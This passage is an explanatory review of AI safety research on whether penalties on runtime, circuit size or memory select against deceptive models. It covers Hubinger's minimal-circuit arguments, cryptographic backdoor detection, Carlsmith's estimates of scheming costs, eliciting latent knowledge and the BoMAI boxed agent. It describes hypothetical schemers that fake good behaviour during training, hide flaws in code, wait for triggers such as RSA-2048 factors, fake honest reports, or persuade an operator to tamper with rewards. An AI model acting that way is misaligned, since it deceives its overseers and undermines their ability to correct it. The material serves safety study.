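Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the smallest circuit would be a learner. If selection for speed removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also remove the search and keep only its result. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster. A circuit that handles several tasks could identify the one it faces and then run the best policy for that task.

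Hubinger's answer is that storing policies gets more expensive with every task, while a learner can use the same gates for all of them. Suppose each stored policy takes $10^5$ gates and a learner takes $10^9$. With $N$ tasks, storage is cheaper as long as

$$10^5 N < 10^9$$

so the learner is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. With 100 tasks, the stored policies take only $10^7$ gates, a hundredth of the learner's size. Hubinger accepts that the smallest circuit will probably look like a lookup table at first, and claims only that a learner takes over at some finite number of tasks.

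Shah, however, expects a combination of very good heuristics, which could share parts instead of storing a separate policy for every task. If the shared parts take $10^7$ gates and each task adds only $10^4$, the heuristics need fewer gates than separate policies once there are more than 111 tasks, and the learner is smaller than the heuristics only above 99,000 tasks. A circuit also can't loop, so the learner needs separate gates for every step of its training. If a multiplication takes 1,000 gates, a learner with $10^9$ gates can do only a million multiplications, which is very few for a search that has to find policies capable of deception. A learner with $10^{15}$ gates would be smaller than separate stored policies only if there were more than ten billion tasks.

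There may well be that many tasks. Forty images with two possible labels each can be labeled in about a trillion ways, and each labeling defines a task. But most labelings have no pattern, so no learner could do better than guess on them, and only the structured ones favor learning.

Hubinger gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (one shaped like a bowl). There are infinitely many such functions, and he said he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. Shah agreed that a lookup table can't handle infinitely many inputs, though he noted that any real system receives only finitely many. He still thought of meta-learning as something people do when they don't know enough about a problem to write down good heuristics, and he didn't expect it to be the fastest solution.

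The example also doesn't show that the learner has to search for policies. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function searches for a number rather than a policy that could be deceptive. A circuit could also learn from each new dataset by giving a new image the label of the most similar example, without ever producing a policy that has goals. Hubinger's argument requires tasks for which such methods take more gates than a search through policies that can plan, and nobody has proved this for any specific set of tasks.

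### Whether the task or the size criterion is to blame

In Hubinger's counterexample, the smallest circuit runs a search for a policy that solves the task, and it finds a deceptive one because that is the easiest to find. Hubinger remarks that the danger here comes from the learned search process, whereas *Risks from Learned Optimization* was mainly about the danger of a learned objective.

A commenter on Christiano's post found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but asked whether the search for small circuits can itself produce deception, or whether the deception always comes from somewhere else.

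The deception can certainly come from the task. Another commenter imagines training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that later games will be different, so it plays the training games in a way that leaves us vulnerable in the later ones. The smallest circuit that predicts the opponent may have to contain a copy of it. We would then win during training and lose later, but only because we trained the circuit to predict an opponent who was trying to beat us.

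If selecting for small size never created deception on its own, a designer could try to get the model's inner search to select for small size as well. For example, a model might make a long-range forecast by searching for a good predictor and reporting that predictor's answer. A human judge can't check the forecast for years, but knows how the model found the predictor. If the judge understands why a search for small predictors is safer, the judge will trust that search more, and training will reward the model for searching that way. This works only if the safe search is about as effective as the unsafe one, which nobody has shown.

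### Forwarding the guarantee

Selecting a small circuit doesn't make the learner inside it select small policies, which is an instance of the general difficulty Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee". Suppose the learner tries 1,000 policies of $10^5$ gates each and tests each on ten examples. Testing takes $10^9$ gates, and running the winner takes another $10^5$. A winner half the size would save 50,000 gates, or 0.005% of the total, but testing one more candidate would take a million gates, 20 times as many. The size penalty on the whole circuit therefore works against searching for smaller policies.

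An ideal solution would be a fixed point, meaning a selection criterion that favors learners that use the same criterion. Researchers have tried several ways to find one, with little success. One toy model uses an inner search similar to Schmidhuber's FAST. A slight change in the outer penalty can make a completely different program win, so it is hard to prove that any penalty selects an inner search that uses the same penalty.

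Another idea is to require the circuit to be a tree, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Different tasks then can't share gates, so the smallest tree must contain the smallest solution to each task. The guarantee then carries over, but the circuit can become vastly larger, because a tree that uses an intermediate result twice must compute it twice. If this happens at each of 30 successive stages, the tree needs $2^{30}$ copies of the first result, about a billion. Such a circuit probably couldn't generalize.

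A third approach gives the model a tool for testing candidate policies, and the penalty counts only a fraction of the computation used for testing. In the example, counting 1/100,000 of that computation would reduce it to the equivalent of 10,000 gates, so the chosen policy would account for most of the total and the penalty would favor small policies. However, the model might disguise other computations as candidates, so that the penalty undercounts those too. Generating the candidates would also still count in full.

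Hubinger notes that the problem may not be specific to speed. The simplest search procedure doesn't necessarily look for the simplest policies either, at least not by the same definition of simplicity. He concludes that penalizing computation can't solve the problem of inner optimizers by itself, but might be part of a solution, perhaps combined with a penalty on description length.

### Detecting a backdoor with unlimited time

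If small circuits can be deceptive, someone might still catch them when they start to misbehave. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) as a game about backdoors, which are modifications that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger. An attacker picks a function that answers yes or no, and a probability distribution over inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from this distribution. The attacker makes a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can inspect the function completely.

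The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, choose as the trigger an input where they differ, and call either function the original. The defender could then do no better than guess.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can use, and otherwise can't. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

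The defender's strategy is to learn the function from scratch. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, records the function's outputs, and uses them to predict its output on the suspicious input. There is at least an 80% chance that the two functions agree on all 200,000 inputs, in which case the prediction depends only on the original function. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the input is probably the trigger. The bound in the proof shows that this strategy wins more than 98% of the time.

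It fails when $\varepsilon$ is too large because a rich class of functions has no typical behavior to recover. If the class can produce every combination of answers on 1,000 equally likely inputs, the attacker can change one answer, which affects a thousandth of the distribution. The altered function is as ordinary a member of the class as the original, and the original answer can't be inferred from the other 999.

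### Detecting a backdoor in polynomial time

The general strategy for predicting the function's answers takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. The defender can defend efficiently if an algorithm can learn the class of functions efficiently, because the defender can use that algorithm in the same voting strategy.

A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can find backdoors in small trees by checking how deep an input's leaf is. Suppose an attacker alters a tree with 1,000 leaves to change its answer on a randomly chosen trigger, and the two trees differ on at most one input in $2^{40}$. The depths of the trigger's leaves in the two trees must add up to at least 40, because otherwise the trees would differ on too many inputs. The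 trigger has less than a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or more in the original tree, so its leaf in the altered tree is almost certainly deeper than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf deeper than 20, which takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

For circuits of polynomial size, limiting the defender's computing time reverses the result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether a circuit has a backdoor. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates the circuit that computes it. To insert the backdoor, the attacker builds a second circuit with a modified key that works everywhere except on the trigger, writes the opposite answer for the trigger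 directly into the circuit, and obfuscates it. This circuit differs from the original only on the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computation would almost always detect this backdoor. With 100-bit inputs, the circuits differ on about one input in $10^{30}$. If each circuit takes at most a million bits to describe, the VC dimension of the class is at most a million, so this defender would lose fewer than one game in $10^{20}$. A limited defender has enough evidence to detect the backdoor, but using it takes too long. Christiano ran into the same problem in 2018, when obfuscation made it impossible to extract a smaller circuit efficiently even if one existed.

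Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defense is possible for circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length. Limiting depth would exclude many slow computations, but the standard assumption that cube roots are hard to compute in modular arithmetic already rules out an efficient learner for this class, so the defender would need a method that inspects the circuit's structure, like the depth check for trees. Checking each gate for unusual inputs isn't enough. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate regularly receives every combination of inputs, so the trigger doesn't give any gate an unusual combination.

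### From backdoors to deceptive models

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work began, explains what the work could mean for deceptive models. The original function corresponds to a model that always cooperates, and the altered function to a deceptive model. The attacker corresponds to the training process, and the trigger to an input that leads the deceptive model to conclude that training is over.

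If the voting strategy for unlimited defenders worked on deceptive models, a model could escape it only by misbehaving so often that ordinary training would detect and correct the misbehavior, assuming that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But ARC doubts that the strategy would work, because it relies on a random trigger, while a deceptive model uses careful reasoning to choose when to misbehave. Training a new model from scratch could also produce another deceptive model, for the same reasons as the first. A defense that detected the reasoning "I am no longer in training" inside the model would avoid both problems, but a defense for small decision trees is still far from one for neural networks.

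ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. However, trained networks are hard for people to understand, so they may be obfuscated in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, the defender of a real model has access to the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, anyone who knew the original secret key could easily spot the trigger, and records of training might similarly reveal how a model decides when to misbehave.

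Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that obfuscation gives no such protection to an attacker who can specify the trigger only through the labels of training examples. Training a model on these labels is a way of learning the trigger, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover it. If a trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. The proof doesn't apply to deceptive models, because their training labels don't specify when to misbehave, and a defender would have no labeled examples of the trigger before the model first acted on it.

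## The runtime cost of deception against its saving in description length

Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits places the deception inside a learned search, but we can also compare a deceptive model directly with an honest one that does the same task. The deceptive model may have a shorter description because its goal can be very simple, since almost any goal gives it a reason to do well in training. The honest model needs the goal its designers intended, which may take many bits to specify. But the deceptive model takes more steps to run, because it has to work out that good behavior serves its goal.

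The claims that deception can shorten a model's description and that it takes extra computation both go back to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that each time a deceptive model runs, it can look for clues about what training rewards, so its description can leave that information out. An honest model has to start with the full goal, because nothing it learns later gives it a reason to adopt a different one. But a deceptive model has to spend time learning what training rewards and watching for a chance to misbehave. If it has a fixed amount of computation, this leaves less for the task, and its plans may be worse. Hubinger and colleagues didn't know how much computation deception would take, but thought it might be small compared with what a complex task needs.

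They also called a runtime penalty a "double-edged sword", because it can discourage deception but also favors goals that are quick to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning. A runtime penalty may therefore select a model that isn't deceptive but pursues a rough substitute for the intended goal, and the substitute may fail in new situations.

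### The exchange rate between steps and bits

Suppose the honest model takes $T$ steps, and the deceptive model takes $(1+s)T$ steps but has a description $d$ bits shorter. Under a logarithmic penalty of $k$ bits per doubling of runtime, the honest model gets more weight only if

$$k \log_2(1+s) > d.$$

The simpler speed prior has $k = 1$, so a 1% slowdown adds a penalty of $\log_2 1.01 \approx 0.014$ bits. A one-bit saving in description length is about 70 times larger than that, and it outweighs any slowdown short of a doubling. For a 1% slowdown to cancel a one-bit saving, the penalty would have to be about 70 bits per doubling of runtime. To cancel a 1,000-bit saving, it would have to be about 70,000 bits per doubling.

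A linear penalty instead costs $\lambda$ bits for every step, and the honest model gets more weight if

$$\lambda s T > d.$$

If an honest model takes $10^9$ steps, a 1% slowdown adds $10^7$ steps. The break-even rate is therefore $10^{-7}$ bits per step for a one-bit saving and $10^{-4}$ bits per step for a 1,000-bit saving.

The two penalties also treat larger tasks differently. If deciding to behave well takes $10^7$ steps whatever the task, its cost in bits is:

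| Penalty | Honest model takes $10^9$ steps | Honest model takes $10^{12}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per doubling | 0.014 | 0.000014 |
| 70 bits per doubling | 1 | 0.001 |
| $10^{-7}$ bits per step | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{-4}$ bits per step | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A logarithmic penalty depends on the ratio of the two runtimes, so the penalty for a fixed amount of scheming shrinks almost to zero as tasks get harder. A linear penalty adds the same amount for that scheming on every task, but making it strong enough to matter has large effects on everything else the model does. When the penalty for the deceptive model's extra runtime just cancels its saving of $d$ bits, the penalty for the honest model's own runtime is $d/s$ bits, where $s$ is the fractional slowdown from deception. For a 1% slowdown, this is 100 times the saving. If the saving is 1,000 bits, a change that cuts the honest model's runtime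 by a tenth would be favored even if it added almost 10,000 bits of code and worked only on the training data.

So either model can rank higher, depending on the form and strength of the penalty. The ranking also depends on $d$ and $s$, which nobody has measured for a real deceptive model.

### Storing a fact or working it out again

An anonymous 2022 post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, argues that a well-tuned mixture of penalties on runtime and description length would favor honest models. It compares three programs with the same search code and the same knowledge of the world, including that they are in training.

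| Program | What it stores besides the shared code | What it computes besides the task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A rule for finding the task's goal | The goal, using the rule |
| Simple deceptive | A simple goal, and code that connects the task to the outside world | Why doing well serves its own goal, and what training rewards |
| Fast deceptive | The honest program's rule, a simple goal, and a test for whether training is over | The goal, using the rule, and the result of the test |

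A deceptive program could behave honestly unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is too hard to factor during training. Such a program would be very difficult to catch. However, it is slightly longer and slower than the honest program, so no combination of penalties on length and runtime favors it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest program's rule takes 5,000 bits, while the simple deceptive program's goal and connecting code take 500. The task takes $10^9$ steps, and the deceptive program's extra reasoning takes another $10^8$. The deceptive program is then 4,500 bits shorter and 10% slower. At one bit per doubling of runtime, the penalty for the slowdown is 0.14 bits, so the deceptive program is favored by almost 4,500 bits. The honest program is favored if the penalty is above roughly 33,000 bits per doubling, or one bit for every 22,000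 steps.

The post reduces this to the general question of whether storing a useful fact takes more resources than working it out again on every run. The author expects storage to take fewer in most cases, because a search that finds the fact must also consider several wrong candidates. The post's evidence is that programmers keep finding better heuristics for chess programs, and a program without the last few years of them needs vastly more computing power to match one that has them. This shows that stored knowledge can save a lot of search, but not how a trained network would trade one for the other. The author calls the intuition vague and asks others to measure the rate of that trade, which should be possible without very advanced models.

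A commenter objected that a competent model would need hardly any extra time to work out what training rewards, because it has to understand its situation to do the task anyway. The author answered that an honest model could then use the same trick. For example, a customer-service chatbot whose only goal is to do whatever people seem to want sees that they want politeness and is polite. A chatbot that wants to make paperclips must first notice that it can't make many now but may be able to later, then conclude that it should please its overseers, and only then find out that they want politeness. The commenter replied that "I want X" is still a shorter goal than "I want whatever the environment wants", but eventually agreed that the deceptive program must be either slower or more complex than the honest one. This is a weaker claim than the one in the post's title, because a slower program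 can still win if it is shorter.

Another commenter doubted that real models have a neutral search module with a separate place for a goal. The author thought the argument would be stronger if goals were large collections of heuristics, because a second goal would then take up much more space. The same commenter described a model that guards diamonds, learns that people check on them through cameras, and fools the cameras when it can. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this model, which pursues what training rewarded and isn't hiding another goal.

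The argument also assumes that training picks the program with the best combination of length and speed. A model could instead acquire a bad goal early, before it understands its situation, and later behave well to protect that goal. The post sets this possibility aside, but adds that such a model would be under constant pressure from the two penalties and might have to interfere with its own training to keep its goal.

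### Hubinger's doubts

Hubinger, who discussed these ideas at length with the anonymous author, is less hopeful. *Musings on the Speed Prior* accepts that planning to deceive takes an extra step, but gives three reasons why this may not be enough to favor the honest model. First, any usable prior must also reward short descriptions, which makes it very hard to know whether the honest model's extra speed is worth its extra length. Second, a model with memory could store the conclusion it reached in that step instead of working it out again. Third, a model may contain an inner search to which the penalty on runtime doesn't carry over.

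A penalty on circuit size sets a fixed trade-off between runtime and description length, which can't be adjusted. Hubinger sees no particular reason to expect this trade-off to exclude deception, but no strong reason to rule that out either.

Another argument for speed priors comes from the human brain, which has a lot of memory close at hand but carries out each step slowly. It can store information easily but takes a long time to work through long chains of reasoning, so its own learning may be heavily biased toward speed. If we like how people turned out, this may count in favor of speed priors. Hubinger replies that people's values may owe more to the many details evolution built in than to this bias. The brain is better evidence that a learner biased toward speed can be capable than that it will have good values. Hubinger thinks that moving toward speed would probably make models safer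 but might make them less capable, and doubts that this is the best use of whatever loss of capability developers will accept.

### Average runtime and maximum runtime

Paul Colognese, working under Hubinger's guidance, gave a fuller argument in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022). The argument covers every program that spends computation on something that doesn't improve its performance, such as planning a takeover or idling. If two programs perform equally well but one also schemes, the schemer uses more computation on average, so a penalty on average computation counts against it.

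A limit on maximum computation is less useful than a penalty on average computation. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training tasks take a million steps each, and the other ten take a billion. A model needs a limit of at least a billion steps to do the hard tasks, which leaves it 999 million spare steps on every easy one. It could scheme for a million steps on each easy task and stay well within the limit. Its average runtime, however, would rise by 9%, from 10.99 million steps to 11.98 million. A penalty on the average would therefore increase, though at one bit per doubling it would increase by only 0.12 bits. Colognese deliberately leaves description length out of the argument, so it shows the direction of the penalty's effect but not which model is favored overall.

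In theory, a designer could search only among programs with a tiny average runtime, and raise the limit slowly until one of them performs well. Colognese considers several ways to approximate this with neural networks:

- Train a small network, and start again with a larger one if it fails. The repeated training makes this far too expensive.
- Let the network run several times on the same task and read its own earlier output. The designer increases the number of runs until the network performs well, or trains a second model to predict how many runs each task needs.
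- Attach outputs to the earlier layers and penalize the network for relying on later ones, so that it answers easy questions early.

The anonymous post had already proposed increasing the number of runs, arguing that a deceptive program has to do everything the honest one does and more, so the honest program should succeed first. This works only if the increases are small. If an honest program needs 3.2 runs' worth of computation and a deceptive one needs 3.3, both first succeed at four runs, and the limit doesn't separate them. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* raises this problem and predicts that the method would take too much computation in any case. It also objects that answering early doesn't prevent deceptive computation in the early layers. Colognese notes that a model that is already deceptive could deliberately do badly in its early layers to get more time.

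Tests for deception during training could make a speed penalty more effective, since a deceptive model would have to spend computation on passing them. Colognese suggests using such tests first and relying on the penalty for whatever they miss.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the cost

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, tried to estimate both the runtime cost of deception and its saving in description length. A schemer, Carlsmith's term for a deceptive model that seeks power, has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and then keep checking whether the time has come to act. Some schemers would also undermine their overseers in the meantime, such as by hiding flaws in the code they write.

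Carlsmith thinks a schemer's decision to do well at its task probably takes little computation. Checking for opportunities to defect could take much more if people are setting traps. The schemer is then like someone planning a coup in a police state, where the police watch everyone, control the news and stage fake opportunities. If it checks too little, it may get caught or wait too long. If it checks too much, it does worse at its task, which training will correct. Active sabotage takes still more computation, because the schemer has to do something different and hide it. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretends to be loyal can work exactly like a loyal colleague, but a saboteur can't.

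To estimate how much computation the decision alone takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision takes ten steps and must finish before work on the task can begin, it uses about 0.1% of the computation.

Carlsmith then estimates how much a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty then takes up at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. This still overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty in order to fake it. It saves only the parameters that would connect the concept to the model's goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50-bit labels can distinguish them all, so at one parameter per bit the saving is around 50 parameters at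 most.

Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra runtime probably outweighs the benefit of its simplicity. But this depends on treating a given percentage of the computation as about as valuable as the same percentage of the parameters. A speed prior with a penalty of one bit per doubling of runtime gives the opposite result. The penalty for a 0.1% slowdown is 0.0014 bits, so if the schemer's description is 50 bits shorter, the saving is about 35,000 times the penalty. Carlsmith's comparison makes more sense if training does not favor short or fast programs as such, and both resources matter only because the model could use them to get more reward.

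There are other reasons for caution, most of which Carlsmith mentions. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, without delaying it. The machinery for scheming also takes up parameters, which reduces the saving in description length. And the intended goal may already be simple, such as collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is also suspicious of where the simplicity argument leads. If training selected very strongly for simple long-term goals, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing the amount of hydrogen in the universe, if that were the simplest goal available.

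Both effects may be too small to matter. A 0.1% difference in computation affects the outcome only if the training process is very thorough, and Carlsmith thinks choices such as when to stop training could easily matter more. Developers could make the extra computation a greater disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, requiring them to plan in readable text, or setting better traps for deceptive models. Some of these measures come close to just using less capable models.

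Carlsmith also considers, without giving the idea much weight, whether a schemer would be worse at its task because not all of its tastes and habits concern that task. If two equally clever people stack bricks for a million years, and one loves the work while the other is waiting to be paid, the first may well become the better bricklayer.

### What speed penalties do to generalization

A penalty on computation that is strong enough to remove deception might also remove the ability to handle new situations. In Hubinger's example of spheres bouncing in a box, this depends on how the penalty converts computation into bits. With 1,000 spheres, checking every pair for collisions takes 499,500 checks per time step. If each sphere has six neighbors, checking only neighbors takes 3,000, about 166 times fewer. A logarithmic penalty of one bit per doubling gives this local version an advantage of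 7.4 bits, which is probably less than the code needed to pick out the neighbors. Over 1,000 time steps, however, the local version saves about 500 million checks. At $10^{-4}$ bits per check, the linear rate that just cancels deception's 1,000-bit saving in the earlier example, its advantage is about 50,000 bits. That linear penalty would therefore also select the local version, which fails when the spheres mix.

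Programs can also save time by replacing a loop with a fixed number of copies of its contents. If no training example needs more than ten repetitions, ten copies are enough for training, but the program fails on any input that needs more. Hubinger grants that programs that save time in such ways can still generalize to some new inputs. A small circuit for the spheres, for instance, should still handle collisions in new positions within a local region.

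Colognese suggests testing models on new data and rejecting those that fail. A commenter doubts that this would help, because the fastest models that pass the test will mostly be lookup tables with a few more entries. The commenter argues that neural networks generalize because they are biased toward simple functions and the world is fairly simple, so any other bias would make them worse. Another commenter thinks this conclusion is premature, because bounds from Filan and colleagues show that speed priors also predict well in theory.

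Hubinger's empirical argument concerns double descent. As networks get larger, their performance on new data first improves, then worsens until around the size where they can just fit all the training data, and then improves again. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data will be close to the size that performs worst on new data.

A commenter replied that these experiments vary a network's width (the number of units in each layer), which is different from its speed. Networks with the same number of layers take about the same time to run if the hardware can process each layer in parallel. Hubinger also makes this argument in defense of speed priors, and adds that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth need not reduce performance. Carlsmith reports that Rohin Shah has made a separate point, that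 current models don't fit all their training data anyway.

However, the reply works only for penalties on depth, and these are weaker against deception. If a network can compute the decision to behave well in parallel with its work on the task, the decision adds width but no depth, so it doesn't increase the penalty. A penalty on total computation would count the decision, but total computation grows with width, so the double descent argument applies to that penalty.

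Another proposal is to account for wires and space when measuring a circuit's speed. In an idealized circuit, a lookup table with $n$ entries needs a depth of only about $\log_2 n$, which is 40 for a trillion entries. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects that no physical machine could find an entry that quickly, because gates take up room and signals take time to travel along wires. The number of gates a signal can reach in time $t$ grows only as $t^3$, so lookup time grows at least as fast as $n^{1/3}$, which is 10,000 for a trillion entries. If the machine also has to shed its heat, this becomes $n^{1/2}$, or a million. The commenter would therefore pick a simple model of physics and give the most weight to whatever circuit answers first in it.

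Hubinger thought the proposal was basically a penalty on circuit size. The commenter answered that a size penalty favors a deep circuit over a much shallower one with one more gate, while the proposal would usually favor the shallow one. It would also tend to favor two simple circuits over one complicated circuit of about the same size, because the simple circuits need shorter wires. The commenter guessed that this would help with breaking problems into parts, but hadn't tested it. The proposal might also slightly penalize scheming in parallel, since the extra gates take up space and can lengthen the other wires.

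### Using computation time to get honest answers

A related proposal concerns whether a model reports what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ARC, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what a camera in a diamond vault will show, and a second component, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. Both a direct translator, which looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video, do well on these questions. They disagree if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera.

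ARC first considers penalizing length. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model's size is fixed, while the translator may keep getting longer as the predictor's reasoning becomes less like ours. For a large enough predictor, the simulator is shorter.

Penalizing computation time looks more promising, because the simulator has to run its model of a person for even the simplest question. Suppose this takes $10^{10}$ operations, and the translator has to read a thousandth of the predictor's variables at ten operations each. If the predictor has $10^{11}$ variables, the translator needs only $10^9$ operations, fewer than the simulator. With $10^{13}$ variables it needs $10^{11}$, which is more, so the penalty again seems to favor the simulator when the predictor is large. But the simulator's computation time may not stay fixed, because no one can draw every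 possible conclusion from what they see, and a simulator that spends more time reasoning can give better answers. The translator can use the results of the predictor's reasoning without having to repeat it, and these results improve as the predictor grows.

This advantage is fragile. If the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer perfectly in $10^{10}$ operations, its runtime is fixed after all. Harder questions don't necessarily help, since both reporters might fail on an encrypted message. The training data would need many questions on which better reasoning improves the answers and the translator provides it with less computation. The translator also has to be a better use of extra description length than any other change that would make the simulator faster. Hubinger considers this the weakest point, because the prior also has to favor short descriptions, and the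 translator may be too long to be selected, however fast it is.

One of ARC's ideas for penalizing the simulator was to penalize the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it relies on. The translator can stop once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed what the video will show. But a bad reporter could save time by answering "the diamond is safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. If a thief has already disabled the camera but hasn't yet decided whether to steal, this reporter can answer before the translator.

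Another idea was to compare the reporter's answers across many situations and penalize inconsistencies. A reporter that makes up its answers would then have to keep them consistent across situations it can't foresee, which might take more computation than telling the truth. ARC suspected that there is always some way to fake consistency, and that it may take a fixed amount of computation. If so, faking would again take less computation than translating once the predictor is large enough. ARC considered this argument far from conclusive and left open whether some consistency check would give the translator a lasting advantage.

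## Limits on memory

A runtime penalty counts the steps a model takes, but not how much it stores. Storage and time are partly interchangeable, because a model with enough memory can look up a result instead of computing it again. Ample memory can therefore defeat the argument that deception takes too long. A limit on memory can also support a separate safety argument.

### An agent in a sealed room

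Michael Cohen's question-answering agent, whose runtime penalty Dai and Christiano criticized, is called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In each episode, BoMAI maximizes only that episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining time.

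An ordinary reinforcement learner has a reason to seek power, because with enough power it could set its own reward. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves the room after the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside it cannot increase those rewards.

However, BoMAI has to learn this. It plans with its highest-weighted world-model, a program that predicts replies and rewards from BoMAI's actions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes two world-models that fit the same data. One outputs the reward that the operator types. The other simulates the world for another year and outputs the number the computer then has stored as the reward. Their outputs match as long as nobody tampers with the computer. But if BoMAI plans with the second, it has a reason to talk the operator into starting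 something outside that will later overwrite the number.

As with the maze and the green arrow, the data fit two goals, and the bias of the outer search determines which one results. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on anything the episode's actions influenced outside the room. They need a prior that favors benign world-models over equally accurate harmful ones.

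### From a runtime penalty to a memory penalty

The 2019 version penalized runtime, multiplying a world-model's weight by a constant $\beta$ below 1 for every computation step it was allowed per episode. To make sure that the harmful model was slower, the design required the operator to take a drug that causes amnesia when leaving some episodes, chosen at random. A model that predicts events a year ahead has to predict whether the operator will forget the episode, and a wrong prediction wastes computation. If the operator takes the drug half the time and each wrong prediction wastes a million steps, the harmful model needs 500,000 extra steps per episode on average. Cohen and colleagues said they hoped future research would make this feature unnecessary.

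The version published in 2020 penalizes memory instead. In an update to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen calls the new prior "much better" and notes that it needs neither the drug nor the assumption about wasted computation. Cohen doesn't explain the change further, but a memory penalty also helps with Dai's worry that an accurate model of quantum physics would be too slow to win. Given enough time, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer using little memory, by adding up the possible histories one at a time. For 100 quantum bits and 1,000 operations, storing the full quantum state takes about $10^{30}$ numbers, while the sum over histories needs only a few thousand bits.

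Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the memory version in full. Each world-model has two stores. It can use a small one, with $\ell$ bits, at any time. The other is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes, when it can't output anything. The prior weight of a world-model is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}}{S^2 N_S}$$

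where $S$ is the number of internal states of the machine that runs it, and $N_S$ is the number of machines with that many states. The denominator works like a penalty on description length. The numerator penalizes memory during episodes, and it includes the states because a machine could otherwise use them as extra storage. Doubling the number of states counts as one more bit of memory.

A benign world-model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. If the operator spends an hour in the room, the model simulates only the room for that hour, then uses the unlimited store to simulate the rest of the world before the next episode. A model in which the outside world affects the current reward has to simulate it during the episode, in the store that the prior penalizes.

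### The theorem

The result depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate world-model. The assumption is that any harmful world-model uses more memory than $\mu$ if its predictions are close enough to the truth. The intuition is that simulating the room and the outside takes more memory than simulating the room alone. The theorem is then

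$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}\big] = 1.$$

The proof combines three facts:

- As data comes in, the predictions of the leading world-model approach the truth, so from some episode on they are as close as the assumption requires.
- If $\beta$ is small enough, the leading model eventually uses no more memory than $\mu$, with a probability close to 1. Suppose $\mu$ starts with over 1,000 times the combined weight of all models that use more memory. The chance that one of them keeps returning to the lead is then below one in a thousand.
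- By the assumption, an accurate harmful model uses more memory than $\mu$. It therefore can't be in the lead once both of the other conditions hold.

BoMAI also becomes capable. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. They also prove that the probability of the mentor taking over, which depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn, falls to zero. Both results require the true world to be among BoMAI's world-models, an assumption that makes the agent impossible to run in practice.

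The theorem covers only ambitions outside the room, so BoMAI may still deceive the operator to get a high reward. Dai worried that it might do so with persuasive but harmful ideas, which the operator would then spread.

### Testing the assumption

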